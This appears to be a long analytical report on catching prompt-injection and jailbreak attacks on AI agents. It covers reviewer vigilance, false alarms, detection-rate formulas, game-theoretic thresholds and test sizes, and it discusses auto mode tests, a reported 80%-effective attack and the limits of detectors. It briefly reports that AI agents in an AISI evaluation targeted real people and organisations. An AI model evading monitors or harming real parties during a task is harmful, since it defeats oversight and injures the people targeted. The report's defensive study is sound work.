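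Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe three possible reasons people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, or look less at the places where a target would be. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 students to see whether they had looked at the targets they missed. In the ordinary condition, students never looked at the target in 17.8% of the displays that contained one. The players who approved a script whose contents were on the screen may also have failed to look at it.

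Reading a command differs from searching for a letter among other letters, so these effects may not be the same size for commands. In the closest experiment with text, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people became worse at detecting malicious emails as those emails became rarer. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) notes that this drop appeared only when 1% of the emails were malicious. In the invented example with a million tool outputs, 0.09% of the alarms were true, which is less than a tenth of the lowest rate in either experiment.

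### Attention over time

Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for something that seldom happens, and it tends to fall during a long watch. Monitoring security alerts is a typical vigilance task. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes it as monotonous work that demands close attention for long periods and in which most alerts are false. The decline in vigilance is hard to measure in real analysts. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* tested working analysts in Australia on a laboratory task, but notes that the small sample and the length of the task limit how far the results apply to analysts in general.

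The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is consistent with a loss of vigilance. In the browser game, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more towards the end, although time pressure may have caused the later misses.

Researchers disagree about how far inattention also explains the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches and concluded that mind wandering causes most misses of rare targets. But in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people searched for two targets at once and missed the rarer one more often. Mind wandering alone should make people miss both at the same rate, so expectation probably also plays a part. If it does, short shifts and frequent breaks would help with only part of the problem.

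### What false alarms do to a reviewer

Axelsson suspected that false alarms would make security officers stop trying. *A Controlled Experiment* tested this with 51 people, mostly computing students, who acted as junior security analysts. After some training, each reviewed 50 alarms about logins from two distant places and decided which to pass to a senior analyst. In one group, 25 of the 50 alarms were real, compared with seven in the other.

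| | Half the alarms false | 86% of the alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms passed on, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Real alarms passed on, median | 83% | 86% |
| Precision of the alarms passed on, median | 80% | 33% |
| Average time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The difference in the share of real alarms passed on wasn't statistically significant, but with 51 people and only seven real alarms in one group, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of ten percentage points. Precision was significantly lower in the second group, which had more false alarms to get wrong. Both groups made the right decision about 75% of the time, which implies that each wrongly passed on roughly a quarter of its false alarms. The lower precision therefore doesn't show that the second group judged worse.

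So an 86% false-alarm share makes the work take longer but doesn't clearly make people miss attacks, at least in a session of under an hour. These participants also caught about five times the share that Anthropic's testers did. Judging alarms was their only task, they had written guidance on how to do it, and at least one alarm in seven was real. A catch rate of 70% or so is possible under good conditions, but this experiment doesn't show how much of it would remain after a month of alarms that are nearly all false.

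In earlier experiments, people who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on it at roughly those rates. When they had no way to check the alarms, they tended to obey all of them or ignore them all.

If a reviewer can't tell which alarms are true, but follows them at the rate at which they are true, the share of flagged attacks the reviewer stops will equal the precision. That is 38% in the example with 10,000 items, and about one in 1,100 in the example with a million tool outputs. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the experiments didn't test precision below 25%, but it shows that review could fail almost completely if reviewers know only how often the detector's alarms are true.

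For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks and investigate alarms. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, but 18 said that a person has to take part in the first analysis.

The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres. Most of what the practitioners called false positives were correct detections with an innocent explanation, such as an outdated program that the company keeps on purpose. A more accurate detector wouldn't remove these alarms, because the reviewer has to know something about the company to recognise them as harmless.

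Alahmadi and colleagues also describe how the US retailer Target lost customers' credit card data in 2013. A new detection tool had found the attackers' software, and a team in Bangalore had passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who ignored it. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's staff had turned that function off. Most centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms could disrupt the business. False alarms can therefore lead an organisation to rely on human reviewers and then wear those reviewers down. Nobody can be sure why the Minneapolis team ignored the alarm, so the case doesn't prove that this happened at Target.

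### Trusting the software

People also tend to accept an automated system's output without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer who always trusts the detector will stop every attack it flags, but will also block every harmless item it flags and miss every attack it doesn't flag.

Li and colleagues found that participants who had little trust in the agent's answers during a task noticed something wrong 23% of the time, compared with 7% of the time for those who trusted them more. This is a correlation, and people may have lost trust because they had noticed something. Participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack often said afterwards that they trusted such systems more, and one explained that the alerts had improved their "overall sense of safety".

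Technical expertise did not clearly help participants notice attacks. With only the notice at the start, 6.8% of IT professionals noticed an attack, compared with 9.6% of other participants. Li and colleagues call this an expert's paradox, but with groups of 69 and 114, the difference could easily be chance. Still, the result gives operators reason to doubt that hiring programmers as reviewers would be enough.

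### Measures that might raise the catch rate

The simplest measure is to ask people to make fewer, more serious decisions. The case for it is strong but indirect. People reject plans far more often than single actions, they stop fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and they find common targets more reliably than rare ones. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers also wanted agents to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. But Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so showing people fewer prompts won't be enough if the remaining ones look the same as before.

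A second measure is to show the evidence with the alarm. In Li and colleagues' study, alerts helped most when people could check the output quickly. With alerts, the rate of noticing rose from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email, where checking took more work. The percentages suggest that only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, so the pattern is plausible but not well established.

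The survey results are consistent with this. Developers who inspect the exact changes to a file were less likely to approve the riskiest kinds of action without close review. In the browser game, however, most players approved the script even though the evidence was on the screen. An operator should put the one fact that matters, such as the address that will receive the data, in the question itself rather than in a nearby log. Alahmadi and colleagues similarly conclude that a useful alarm has to include an explanation and the context an analyst needs.

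Inserted test cases have the best experimental support. Becker and colleagues mixed searches with known targets into a long run of searches where targets were rare, and told people after each test case whether they had found the target. In their first experiment, with 102 students, the test cases raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. People found more of the real targets, with no increase in false alarms. In the eye-tracking experiment, the share of real targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

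People improved only at finding the kinds of target they had practised on. When students searched for two kinds but the test cases contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. Test cases based on last year's attacks may therefore not help reviewers catch a new kind of attack, which an adaptive attacker will look for.

Test cases are also practical only if the number of alarms is already small. In the example with a million tool outputs, reviewers faced about 10,000 alarms a day. For a quarter of the items they see to be dangerous, as in the first experiment, they would need about 3,300 test cases a day. If a second program first cut the alarms to 109, about 25 test cases would be enough, and the reviewer could check them in 50 minutes.

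Test cases measure reviewers' performance, whether or not they improve it. Many countries require airports to use a system that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage, tells the screener at once that the image was a test, and records each screener's results. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) applies the same idea to security operations centres by injecting synthetic attacks and comparing the accuracy of analysts' reports under different detector settings. With 100 test cases, an operator can estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points, which is much better than borrowing a figure from someone else's study. The estimate applies only to attacks that resemble the tests.

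Evidence that a second reviewer helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second person reduced the low-prevalence effect and another, by Wolfe's group, in which a second person didn't. If reviewers' mistakes were independent, two people who each stop 13.6% of dangerous items would together stop about 25%, and it would take 16 such people to reach 90%. Two people who each stop 70% would together stop 91%. Reviewers' mistakes probably aren't independent, though, because an item that looks harmless to one person tends to look harmless to the next.

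In search experiments, the low-prevalence effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, and when an eye tracker showed them which areas they hadn't yet looked at. Disabling the "approve" button for a few seconds is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Rewards may help more, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that they weaken the effect. Some security operations centres judge analysts by how many alarms they close, and this finding is a reason not to.

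## How can the required detection rate be calculated for a given system?

An operator who has estimated the reviewer catch rate h can combine it with the detection rate d to get the stop rate, the share of attacks that the detector and reviewers together stop. To find the detection rate a system needs, the operator decides how much loss is tolerable, calculates the stop rate that keeps losses within that limit, and then solves for d.

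### Stop rates for the three arrangements

In the table below, s is the stop rate the operator wants, and r is the share of blocked attacks that someone releases on appeal.

| Arrangement | Stop rate | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| A: a person decides on each flagged item | d × h | s / h |
| B: a person reviews every action | h | none |
| C: the detector blocks by itself | d × (1 − r) | s / (1 − r) |

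Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks, reviewers stop 70% of the dangerous items they see, and 2% of blocked attacks get through on appeal. The stop rate is then 63% in arrangement A, 70% in B and 88% in C. The 70% for B is probably too high, because people who review every action see far more harmless items and catch fewer of the dangerous ones.

For arrangement A, the operator has to measure h on flagged items. The product d × h is then exact, even if people and software tend to miss the same attacks. A catch rate measured on all dangerous items could be misleading, because the attacks a detector flags are often the ones that look dangerous to people too.

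Neither d nor h can exceed 100%, so their product can't exceed either of them. If an operator needs to stop 99.9% of attacks and reviewers catch 95% of the flagged ones, the detector would have to flag 99.9/95, or about 105%, of attacks, which is impossible. The operator has to raise the reviewers' catch rate or take the final decision away from them.

*Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) derives the same product for two independent detectors when the operator responds only if both raise an alarm. If the operator responds to an alarm from either, the miss rates multiply instead. In the paper's example, one detector catches 72% of attacks and the other 52%. Together they catch 37% under the "both" rule and 87% under the "either" rule, but the false alarm rate rises from 15 in 100 million under "both" to 115,000 in 100 million under "either".

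Arrangement A follows the "both" rule, with a person as the second detector. It suits systems where acting on a false alarm is very harmful. Where missed attacks are the greater worry, it gives worse protection than the detector alone.

### From tolerable loss to a stop rate

Let a be the number of attempted attacks a year, q the chance that an unstopped attack succeeds, and L the harm from each success. The average yearly loss is a × (1 − s) × q × L. If the operator can tolerate a loss of T a year, the stop rate has to be at least:

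s = 1 − T / (a × q × L)

The three systems in the next table are invented, and every unstopped attack on them succeeds, so q is 1.

| System | Attempts a year | Harm per success | Tolerance | Required stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop assistant that grants refunds | 10,000 | $50 | $100,000 a year | 80% |
| Agent that pays invoices | 1,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 a year | 99% |
| Agent that can read patient records | 100 | No price set | 1% chance of any success in a year | about 99.99% |

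Without protection, the shop would lose $500,000 a year. It can tolerate a fifth of that, so it can let one attack in five through. The invoice agent would lose $20 million, and the company can tolerate 1% of that.

The hospital with the patient records limits the probability of a leak instead of its cost. If attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is s^100, which must be at least 99%. The required stop rate is therefore 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%. The hospital faces the fewest attempts but needs by far the highest stop rate, because it can't average its losses over many small incidents.

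The required detection rates are lower if the model itself resists some attacks. If only one unstopped attack in ten succeeded, the hospital would need a detection rate of 99.9% and the invoice agent 90%. The shop would need no detector, since its average loss would be $50,000. The operator has to measure this success rate, q, on attacks that have passed the detector, because attacks that are hard to detect may also be better at misleading the model.

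The number of attempts is usually the least certain input. It has to include retries, and an attacker who succeeds may make more attempts. Doubling the number of attempts halves the miss rate an operator can accept, so the shop would then need a detection rate of 90% and the invoice agent 99.5%.

Even if all the inputs are right, T is only an average. The invoice agent would average ten successful attacks a year, but in about one year in twenty it would have more than 15, costing over $300,000. If attackers shared a method that the detector missed, losses would cluster far more than this. A company that couldn't survive such a year should limit the probability of a large loss, as the hospital does.

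### From a stop rate to a detector

The shop has the easiest target, but arrangement A might not meet it. If reviewers catch 90% of flagged attacks, the detector has to flag 89% of all attacks. If reviewers catch less than 80%, no detector is good enough. In the login experiment, where judging alarms was people's only task, they escalated 69% to 78% of the real ones on average. The shop would probably have to let the detector block attacks by itself. If 2% of blocked attacks were then released on appeal, the detector would need to catch 82% of all attacks.

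For the invoice agent, arrangement A would require a detector and reviewers that each catch more than 99%, for example 99.5%. The hospital could use A only if its reviewers missed fewer than one flagged attack in 10,000. In arrangement C, releasing one blocked attack in 10,000 on appeal would leave almost no allowance for attacks the detector misses.

A detector that catches enough attacks may still raise too many false alarms. For the next table, suppose that each system screens 10 million items a year and has one reviewer, who can check 240 alarms a day on 250 working days, or 60,000 a year. Suppose also that the detection rate equals the required stop rate, which is the lowest it could be.

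| System | True alarms a year | Highest false-positive rate one person can handle | Precision at that rate | Highest false-positive rate if half the alarms are to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 8,000 | 0.52% | 13% | 0.08% |
| Invoices | 990 | 0.59% | 1.7% | 0.01% |
| Patient records | 100 | 0.60% | 0.17% | 0.001% |

The staffing limit is nearly the same for all three because false alarms take up most of the reviewer's time. The limit for useful alarms is 80 times stricter for the hospital than for the shop. At the staffing limit, the hospital's reviewer would see one real attack in about 600 alarms and would have to recognise practically every attack.

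Current detectors could meet the shop's requirement. The two-stage classifier in Claude Code caught 83% of the cases where an agent overstepped on its own, while blocking 0.4% of harmless actions. Those rates would meet the 80% target and the staffing limit, but not the stricter limit of 0.08%. The shop would still need its own test, because those cases were not attacks. The invoice agent needs a 99% detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which none of the detectors described above has shown.

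An operator who can't find a suitable detector can change the other terms in the formula. If a bank limit capped the harm at $2,000 per fraudulent payment, the invoice agent would need to stop 90% of attacks instead of 99%.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

The operator also has to decide where on the detector's curve to set the threshold. The standard method in detection theory bases this choice on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms each cause.

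For any score, let the likelihood ratio be how common that score is among attacks divided by how common it is among harmless items. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of an attack before screening, π/(1 − π), gives the odds that an item with that score is an attack. Flagging the item is worthwhile if those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives the rule:

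flag if likelihood ratio > ((1 − π)/π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For the shop, π is 0.1% and a miss costs $50. If two minutes of review cost $1, the right-hand side is 999 × 1/50, or about 20. The shop should flag an item only if its score is at least 20 times as common among attacks as among harmless items.

This number is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold. At a slope of 20, raising the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points is worthwhile only if it raises the detection rate by at least two points. With a two-point gain, the shop would pay about $10,000 a year to review the extra false alarms and avoid $10,000 in refunds by catching 200 more attacks.

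The rule assumes that reviewers stop every flagged attack. If they stop only a share h, each true alarm saves on average only h times the cost of a miss, and the likelihood ratio needed to justify a flag is 1/h times as high. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, the shop's cut-off would rise from 20 to about 147. On cost grounds, weak reviewers are therefore a reason to flag fewer inputs, since most of the extra alarms from flagging more would achieve nothing.

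For the invoice agent, the same calculation gives a cut-off of 0.5, so the operator should flag items even when their scores are twice as common among harmless items as among attacks. That could produce millions of alarms a year, but the reviewer can check only 60,000. The $1 cost of a false alarm is too low because each false alarm also takes up time the reviewer could have spent on another alarm.

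Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe what an operator can do when there are more false alarms than staff can handle. The operator assigns a higher cost to each false alarm and recalculates the threshold, repeating this if there are still too many. Eventually, the lowest-cost choice may be to ignore the detector altogether. Cárdenas and colleagues take this as a sign that the detector isn't good enough for its environment, and that the operator should hire more people or buy a better detector.

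A threshold with the lowest cost can still leave a large loss. Ulvila and Gaffney worked through an example based on a 1998 test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, with simulated network traffic at an Air Force base. There were 43 attempted intrusions among 660,000 sessions in a day. They measured cost in units of one false alarm and set the cost of a miss at C such units, so the average cost per session was:

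(1 − π) × f + C × π × (1 − d)

With C at 500, the least costly of the detector's five settings caught 72% of intrusions at a false-positive rate of 15 in 100,000. On a day like the one in the test, it would raise about 99 false alarms and miss 12 intrusions. The missed intrusions account for over 98% of the remaining cost. The operator still has to decide whether 12 successful intrusions a day are tolerable.

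### When the attacker reacts to the threshold

The cost rule treats the base rate and the scores of attacks as fixed. An attacker who knows the threshold can raise the base rate by attacking more often, or change the scores by choosing attacks that score just below the threshold. The operator then wants to move the threshold, and the attacker adapts again. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own.

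The equilibrium often requires the defender to act at random. Cárdenas and colleagues illustrate this with a sensor that monitors whether a computer in a wireless network forwards its neighbours' messages. The sensor flags 75% of misbehaviour and 50% of normal behaviour. The opponent decides how often to misbehave and wants the operator to be wrong as often as possible. The operator has these options:

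- Always trust the sensor. An opponent who never misbehaves makes the operator wrong 50% of the time.
- Always ignore the sensor. An opponent who always misbehaves makes the operator wrong every time.
- Trust the sensor on a random 80% of occasions and raise no alarm on the rest. The operator then flags 60% of misbehaviour and 40% of normal behaviour, and is wrong 40% of the time whatever the opponent does.

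Randomising lowers the detection rate from 75% to 60% but also reduces the worst-case error from 50% to 40%, so maximising the detection rate is not always the best defence against an opponent who can adapt.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, prove a more general result. In their model, an attacker earns a reward that depends on the attack and incurs a fixed penalty if detected. The defender wants to catch attacks without flagging too many ordinary users. At equilibrium, the defender chooses at random among thresholds on the attacker's reward, and the attacker imitates only the normal behaviour that brings the highest payoff.

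The threshold should depend on the attacker's reward. Suppose that an attacker can make an agent transfer $200, $500 or $800, and keeps the money even if the detector later flags the transfer. Being caught costs the attacker $1,000 in future thefts. If the operator flags every transfer of $500 or more and no smaller ones, the attacker takes $200 each time and is never caught. If the operator instead flags the three amounts 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, the expected loss from being caught equals the gain from each theft, so the attacker has no reason to prefer a large theft or to steal at all.

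This works only if being caught is expensive. If being caught costs the attacker only $100, the extra $300 from a $500 transfer outweighs that loss even when detection is certain. Attackers who can cheaply open new accounts or publish new web pages are in this position.

Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Mishra (2002), in *Optimal Design of Information Technology Security Architecture*, model something close to arrangement A, in which an imperfect investigator checks a detector's alarms. Let g be the attacker's gain and P the penalty if the investigator confirms the attack. If the investigator checks every alarm and none of the unflagged activity, the attacker's expected payoff is:

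g − d × h × P

Attacking becomes unprofitable once the stop rate, d × h, exceeds g/P. With a gain of $1,000 and a penalty of $4,000, the stop rate has to be above 25%. If the investigator catches half of the flagged attacks, the detector has to flag more than 50% of all attacks. This is far below the 80% that the shop needs, because the operator only has to make attacking unprofitable, not stop most attacks.

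If d × h is below g/P, checking every alarm isn't enough to deter the attacker, and at the deterrence equilibrium the firm also investigates some users the detector hasn't flagged. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, which seems likely for an anonymous attacker in another country, no detection rate deters the attack. The hospital also couldn't rely on deterrence against someone who wants its records for reasons other than money.

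According to *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, a firm benefits from a detector only if the detection rate is above a critical value set by the attacker's gains and costs. Below that value, the detector leaves the firm worse off, presumably because investigators concentrate on alarms and an attacker who triggers none is less likely to be caught than before. A firm that configures the detector optimally for its attackers is never worse off for having it.

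It is less clear whether operators should use game theory to set their thresholds. *Configuration of Detection Software* found that thresholds based on costs alone are often too strict or too lenient when attackers react, and that game theory leads to lower costs in most circumstances. However, the cost-based method does at least as well when both sides move at the same time and the two methods recommend similar settings. It also needs only the probability of an attack, while game theory requires the attackers' gains and losses, which are hard to estimate. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* argues that ordinary decision analysis can handle strategic opponents equally well in many settings.

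A practical compromise is to keep the cost rule but use pessimistic inputs. Cárdenas and colleagues tried this on other data from the 1998 evaluation, with a simple detector for one kind of software attack. In two weeks of data, the lowest-cost threshold caught all 13 attacks. In three other weeks, the cost per program run at the same threshold was about two and a half times what was expected, although attacks were rarer.

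They then chose a new threshold by assuming that a tenth of attacks would evade the detector and that false alarms would increase slightly. The new threshold had caught only 10 of the 13 attacks in the first two weeks, but in the other three weeks it cost about 60% less than the original. This was one small experiment on old data in which nobody was reacting to the detector, but it suggests that an operator should not choose a threshold just because it did best in a single test.

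### How many attacks a test needs

A claim that a detector catches 99.99% of attacks requires a very large test. If the true miss rate is m and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives the highest miss rate that is still consistent with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

m ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The next table shows how many attacks an operator would need to test for each required stop rate.

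| Stop rate to show | Attacks needed, no misses | Attacks needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

The shop could test whether its detector meets the required rate in an afternoon. At 100 attempts a year, the hospital would need 300 years to observe 30,000 attacks. It would have to generate them instead, but 30,000 variations on a few hundred ideas would not be independent trials.

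If people make the final decision, the test has to include them. An operator can measure d and h separately and multiply them, but reviewers could not judge anywhere near 30,000 flagged attacks under realistic conditions, with harmless items mixed in.

### What no successes in 720 attempts can show

Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's models with auto mode on, running 72 scenarios ten times each for a total of 720 attempts per model, and no attack succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on each model's attack success rate would be 3/720, or about 0.4%.

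Repeated runs of one scenario are unlikely to be independent, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If the ten runs of a scenario provide no more information than one run, only the 72 scenarios count, and the bound is about 4%. If they provide as much information as two independent runs, the bound is about 2%. A 0.4% bound would be low enough to support the invoice agent's 99% requirement, but a 4% bound would not. All three bounds are far too high to support the hospital's requirement.

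These bounds are for the whole system, including the model's own resistance. The test provides much less information about the detector alone. Without auto mode, 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, which corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers three models with 720 attempts each. If auto mode had no effect and attempts were independent, there would still be a 14% chance of seeing no successes in another 2,160 attempts.

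The choice of attacks also matters. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that wasn't among those reported. Anthropic, which commissioned the test, points out that the attacks were therefore new to every model tested. This makes the comparison fairer, but the test is easier for all the models than facing an attacker who has practised on the current version.

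The test may have made protection look weaker than it is, because Trajectory Labs connected the models to a browser with its own software, without the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of everything that might protect a real deployment.

Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he claims works 80% of the time. Even if he is right, this would not contradict the bound of 0.4% or 4%, because the bound applies to attacks drawn from the same source as the 72 scenarios, and Rehberger's attack came from a different source.

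### Failure rates in safety engineering

Engineers who design protection for chemical plants and machinery have long worked with required failure rates. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels. For functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, each level has a range for the average probability that the function fails when needed.

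| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Equivalent stop rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 90% to 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 99% to 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% |

The shop's 80% would be below the lowest level. The invoice agent's 99% is on the border between levels 1 and 2, and the hospital's 99.99% is on the border between 3 and 4.

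The comparison is loose because all three systems face attacks far more often than once a year. For functions in frequent use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. The hospital's limit of 1% a year is about one in a million per hour, in the lowest band on that scale. A required level is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts it is based on.

The principle used for safety valves, starting from a tolerable risk and working back to a failure rate, also works well for detectors. But the probabilities can't be interpreted in the same way, because attackers can search for inputs that the detector misses. If a valve fails on a random 1% of occasions, 100 dangerous rises in pressure lead to one accident on average. If a detector misses 1% of the attacks in a test, an attacker who finds one of the missed attacks may be able to use it 100 times and succeed every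 time.

Backup systems have the same problem. Engineers make two valves less likely to fail together by using different designs and separate power supplies, but an attacker can look for an input that gets past two detectors at once.

Even for accidents, IEC 61508 relies only partly on probabilities. It separates random hardware failures, whose rates engineers can estimate, from design faults, which it addresses mainly through requirements for how engineers develop and check the system. A detector's blind spot is more like a design fault, since the same input can trigger it every time. For deliberate attacks on industrial control systems, a separate series of standards, IEC 62443, defines security levels by the attacker's skill, resources and motivation rather than by a probability of failure.

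## Can detection be the only defence?

Attackers can reuse a detector's blind spot, so some security researchers conclude that a detector isn't a real defence, however high its detection rate in a test. They argue that operators should limit what a successful attack can do.

### The case against relying on a detector

Simon Willison, who pointed out that auto mode still lets 11% of dangerous commands through, has made this argument for years. Willison (2022) wrote in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* that a security measure that works 99% of the time is no good, because attackers will look for the other 1% and find it. In 2025, he called 99% "a failing grade". A detector that catches 95% of attacks misses five times as many as one that catches 99%.

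He also doubted that an operator could ever know the gap had closed. Nobody fully understands how a language model works, so if one model guards another, a fix gives no assurance against the next attack. Anyone who can write English can attempt an attack and adapt what worked for others. The detector also has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to mislead it along with the model.

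Stricter filtering also blocks more harmless text. In the 2000s, some web forums removed anything that looked like HTML, the code web pages are written in, to keep out malicious scripts, which made it impossible to discuss HTML there. Willison predicted that a translation service with a prompt-injection filter would refuse to translate articles about prompt injection, and Shire and Kim's detector later flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on such subjects.

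OpenAI, which sells agents, concedes that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that detectors placed between an agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks. These attacks resemble ordinary correspondence, so recognising one is like recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. One such attack, an email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI, worked in 50% of tests.

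The objection still holds after a long run of failed attacks. In 2026, the developer Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to extract a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for attackers like these is below 0.05% with 95% confidence. But Willison points out that a more sophisticated attack might still succeed, and he advises against deploying any system where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

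### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

Willison takes his standard from SQL injection, an attack on databases. Websites use the language SQL to send commands to their databases. If a site pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can write something that the database treats as part of the command. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the site sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the structure of the command first, so nothing in the text can change it. This protection doesn't depend on detecting attacks.

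In 2022, Willison asked AI companies for the same separation between a developer's instructions and untrusted text. Most of them now let developers put their instructions in a separate "system prompt", but he noted in 2024 that models still sometimes follow instructions in the untrusted text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Training can make a model favour some of that text, but it can't create the firm boundary a database has. He therefore recommends treating the model as a deputy that outsiders can always confuse.

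The comparison is right about how attackers behave, but there is no equivalent remedy inside the model. An operator can still build guarantees into the software around the model, such as a payment system that refuses any transfer above a limit. David C, like Willison, accepts that language models may be unsuitable for some systems because the owners can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The comparison doesn't work for jailbreaks, because the user is entitled to give instructions and the harmful request is one of them. Even a perfect separation between instructions and data would let the request through.

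### Harms that no fixed rule can prevent

A student, a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could all ask a model, in the same words, how a virus enters human cells. Any harm would come from the answer, which reaches the user through the same channel as every other answer, so a sandbox or a limit on network access would not prevent it.

The operator could refuse all questions about biology, answer only verified researchers, or keep the dangerous material out of the model's training data. Each would prevent more useful work than a classifier like Anthropic's current one, which the company reports wrongly refuses about 0.05% of traffic. If the operator wants to answer most biology questions from the public, it has to screen every exchange, and there are too many for people to do this. It then has to rely on a detector as the main control, even if the miss rate is uncomfortably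 high given the harm a missed attack could cause.

A milder version of the problem arises with agents. When a user asks an agent to tidy up, no fixed rule can determine whether the user meant to include a particular file. The classifier in auto mode often gets this wrong, but a rule that allowed or blocked every deletion would also make mistakes.

### What a detector is worth when it misses attacks

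Willison concedes that a 95% effective defence may be enough for some applications, such as those where the worst outcome is a strange answer that only the user sees. In August 2026 he also accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. Anthropic's tester study supports this view, and even a detector that misses 11% of dangerous commands is better than no checks. But Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

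A detector can also deter attackers who are after money, because a higher detection rate makes each successful attack more expensive. In the earlier example with $5 accounts, raising the rate from 60% to 95% multiplied the cost of each success by eight.

An attack that the detector blocks still gives the operator information. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal it early. These failures are useful as a warning only if someone investigates them.

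Suppose the detector blocks whatever it flags, and a person then examines each alarm and recognises a share h of the real attacks. Once the person recognises one, the operator shuts the attacker out. On each try, the detector misses the attack with probability 1 − d, and the person recognises it with probability d × h. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance that the attacker succeeds before anyone recognises an attack is:

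(1 − d) / (1 − d + dh)

| Detection rate | Nobody investigates | Investigator recognises 13.6% | Investigator recognises 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 83% | 49% |
| 95% | 100% | 28% | 7% |
| 99% | 100% | 7% | 1.4% |

If nobody investigates the alarms, a persistent attacker eventually gets through at any of these detection rates. A 95% detector with a good investigator does as well as a 99% detector with a poor one. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the operator responds before the next attempt, and that the attacker can't return, so it suits jailbreaks better than prompt injections.

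Alarms can also limit damage that has already begun. On 28 July 2026, the security team at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of the AI agents in the test had been targeting real people and organisations. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before the alarm, according to AISI's technical paper. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

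A detector can occasionally make things worse. When Rehberger tested his attack on auto mode, Claude sometimes noticed that a malicious program was running and tried to stop it. The classifier had let the program start, but it blocked Claude's command to stop the program.

### Defences that don't have to recognise an attack

Some defences limit what an agent can do whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. The guarantees in the next table hold only if the operator has set the defence up correctly and the software has no exploitable flaw.

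| Defence | What it guarantees | Useful work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent can't reach files or systems outside a closed environment | Tasks that need those files or systems |
| Network limits | Data can't go directly to a destination the operator hasn't approved | Open browsing and the use of new services |
| Least privilege | An attacker who misleads the agent gains only the agent's own permissions | Tasks that turn out to need more access |
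| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't rewrite the plan, and every tool call has to satisfy a policy | Tasks whose steps become clear only from the untrusted text |
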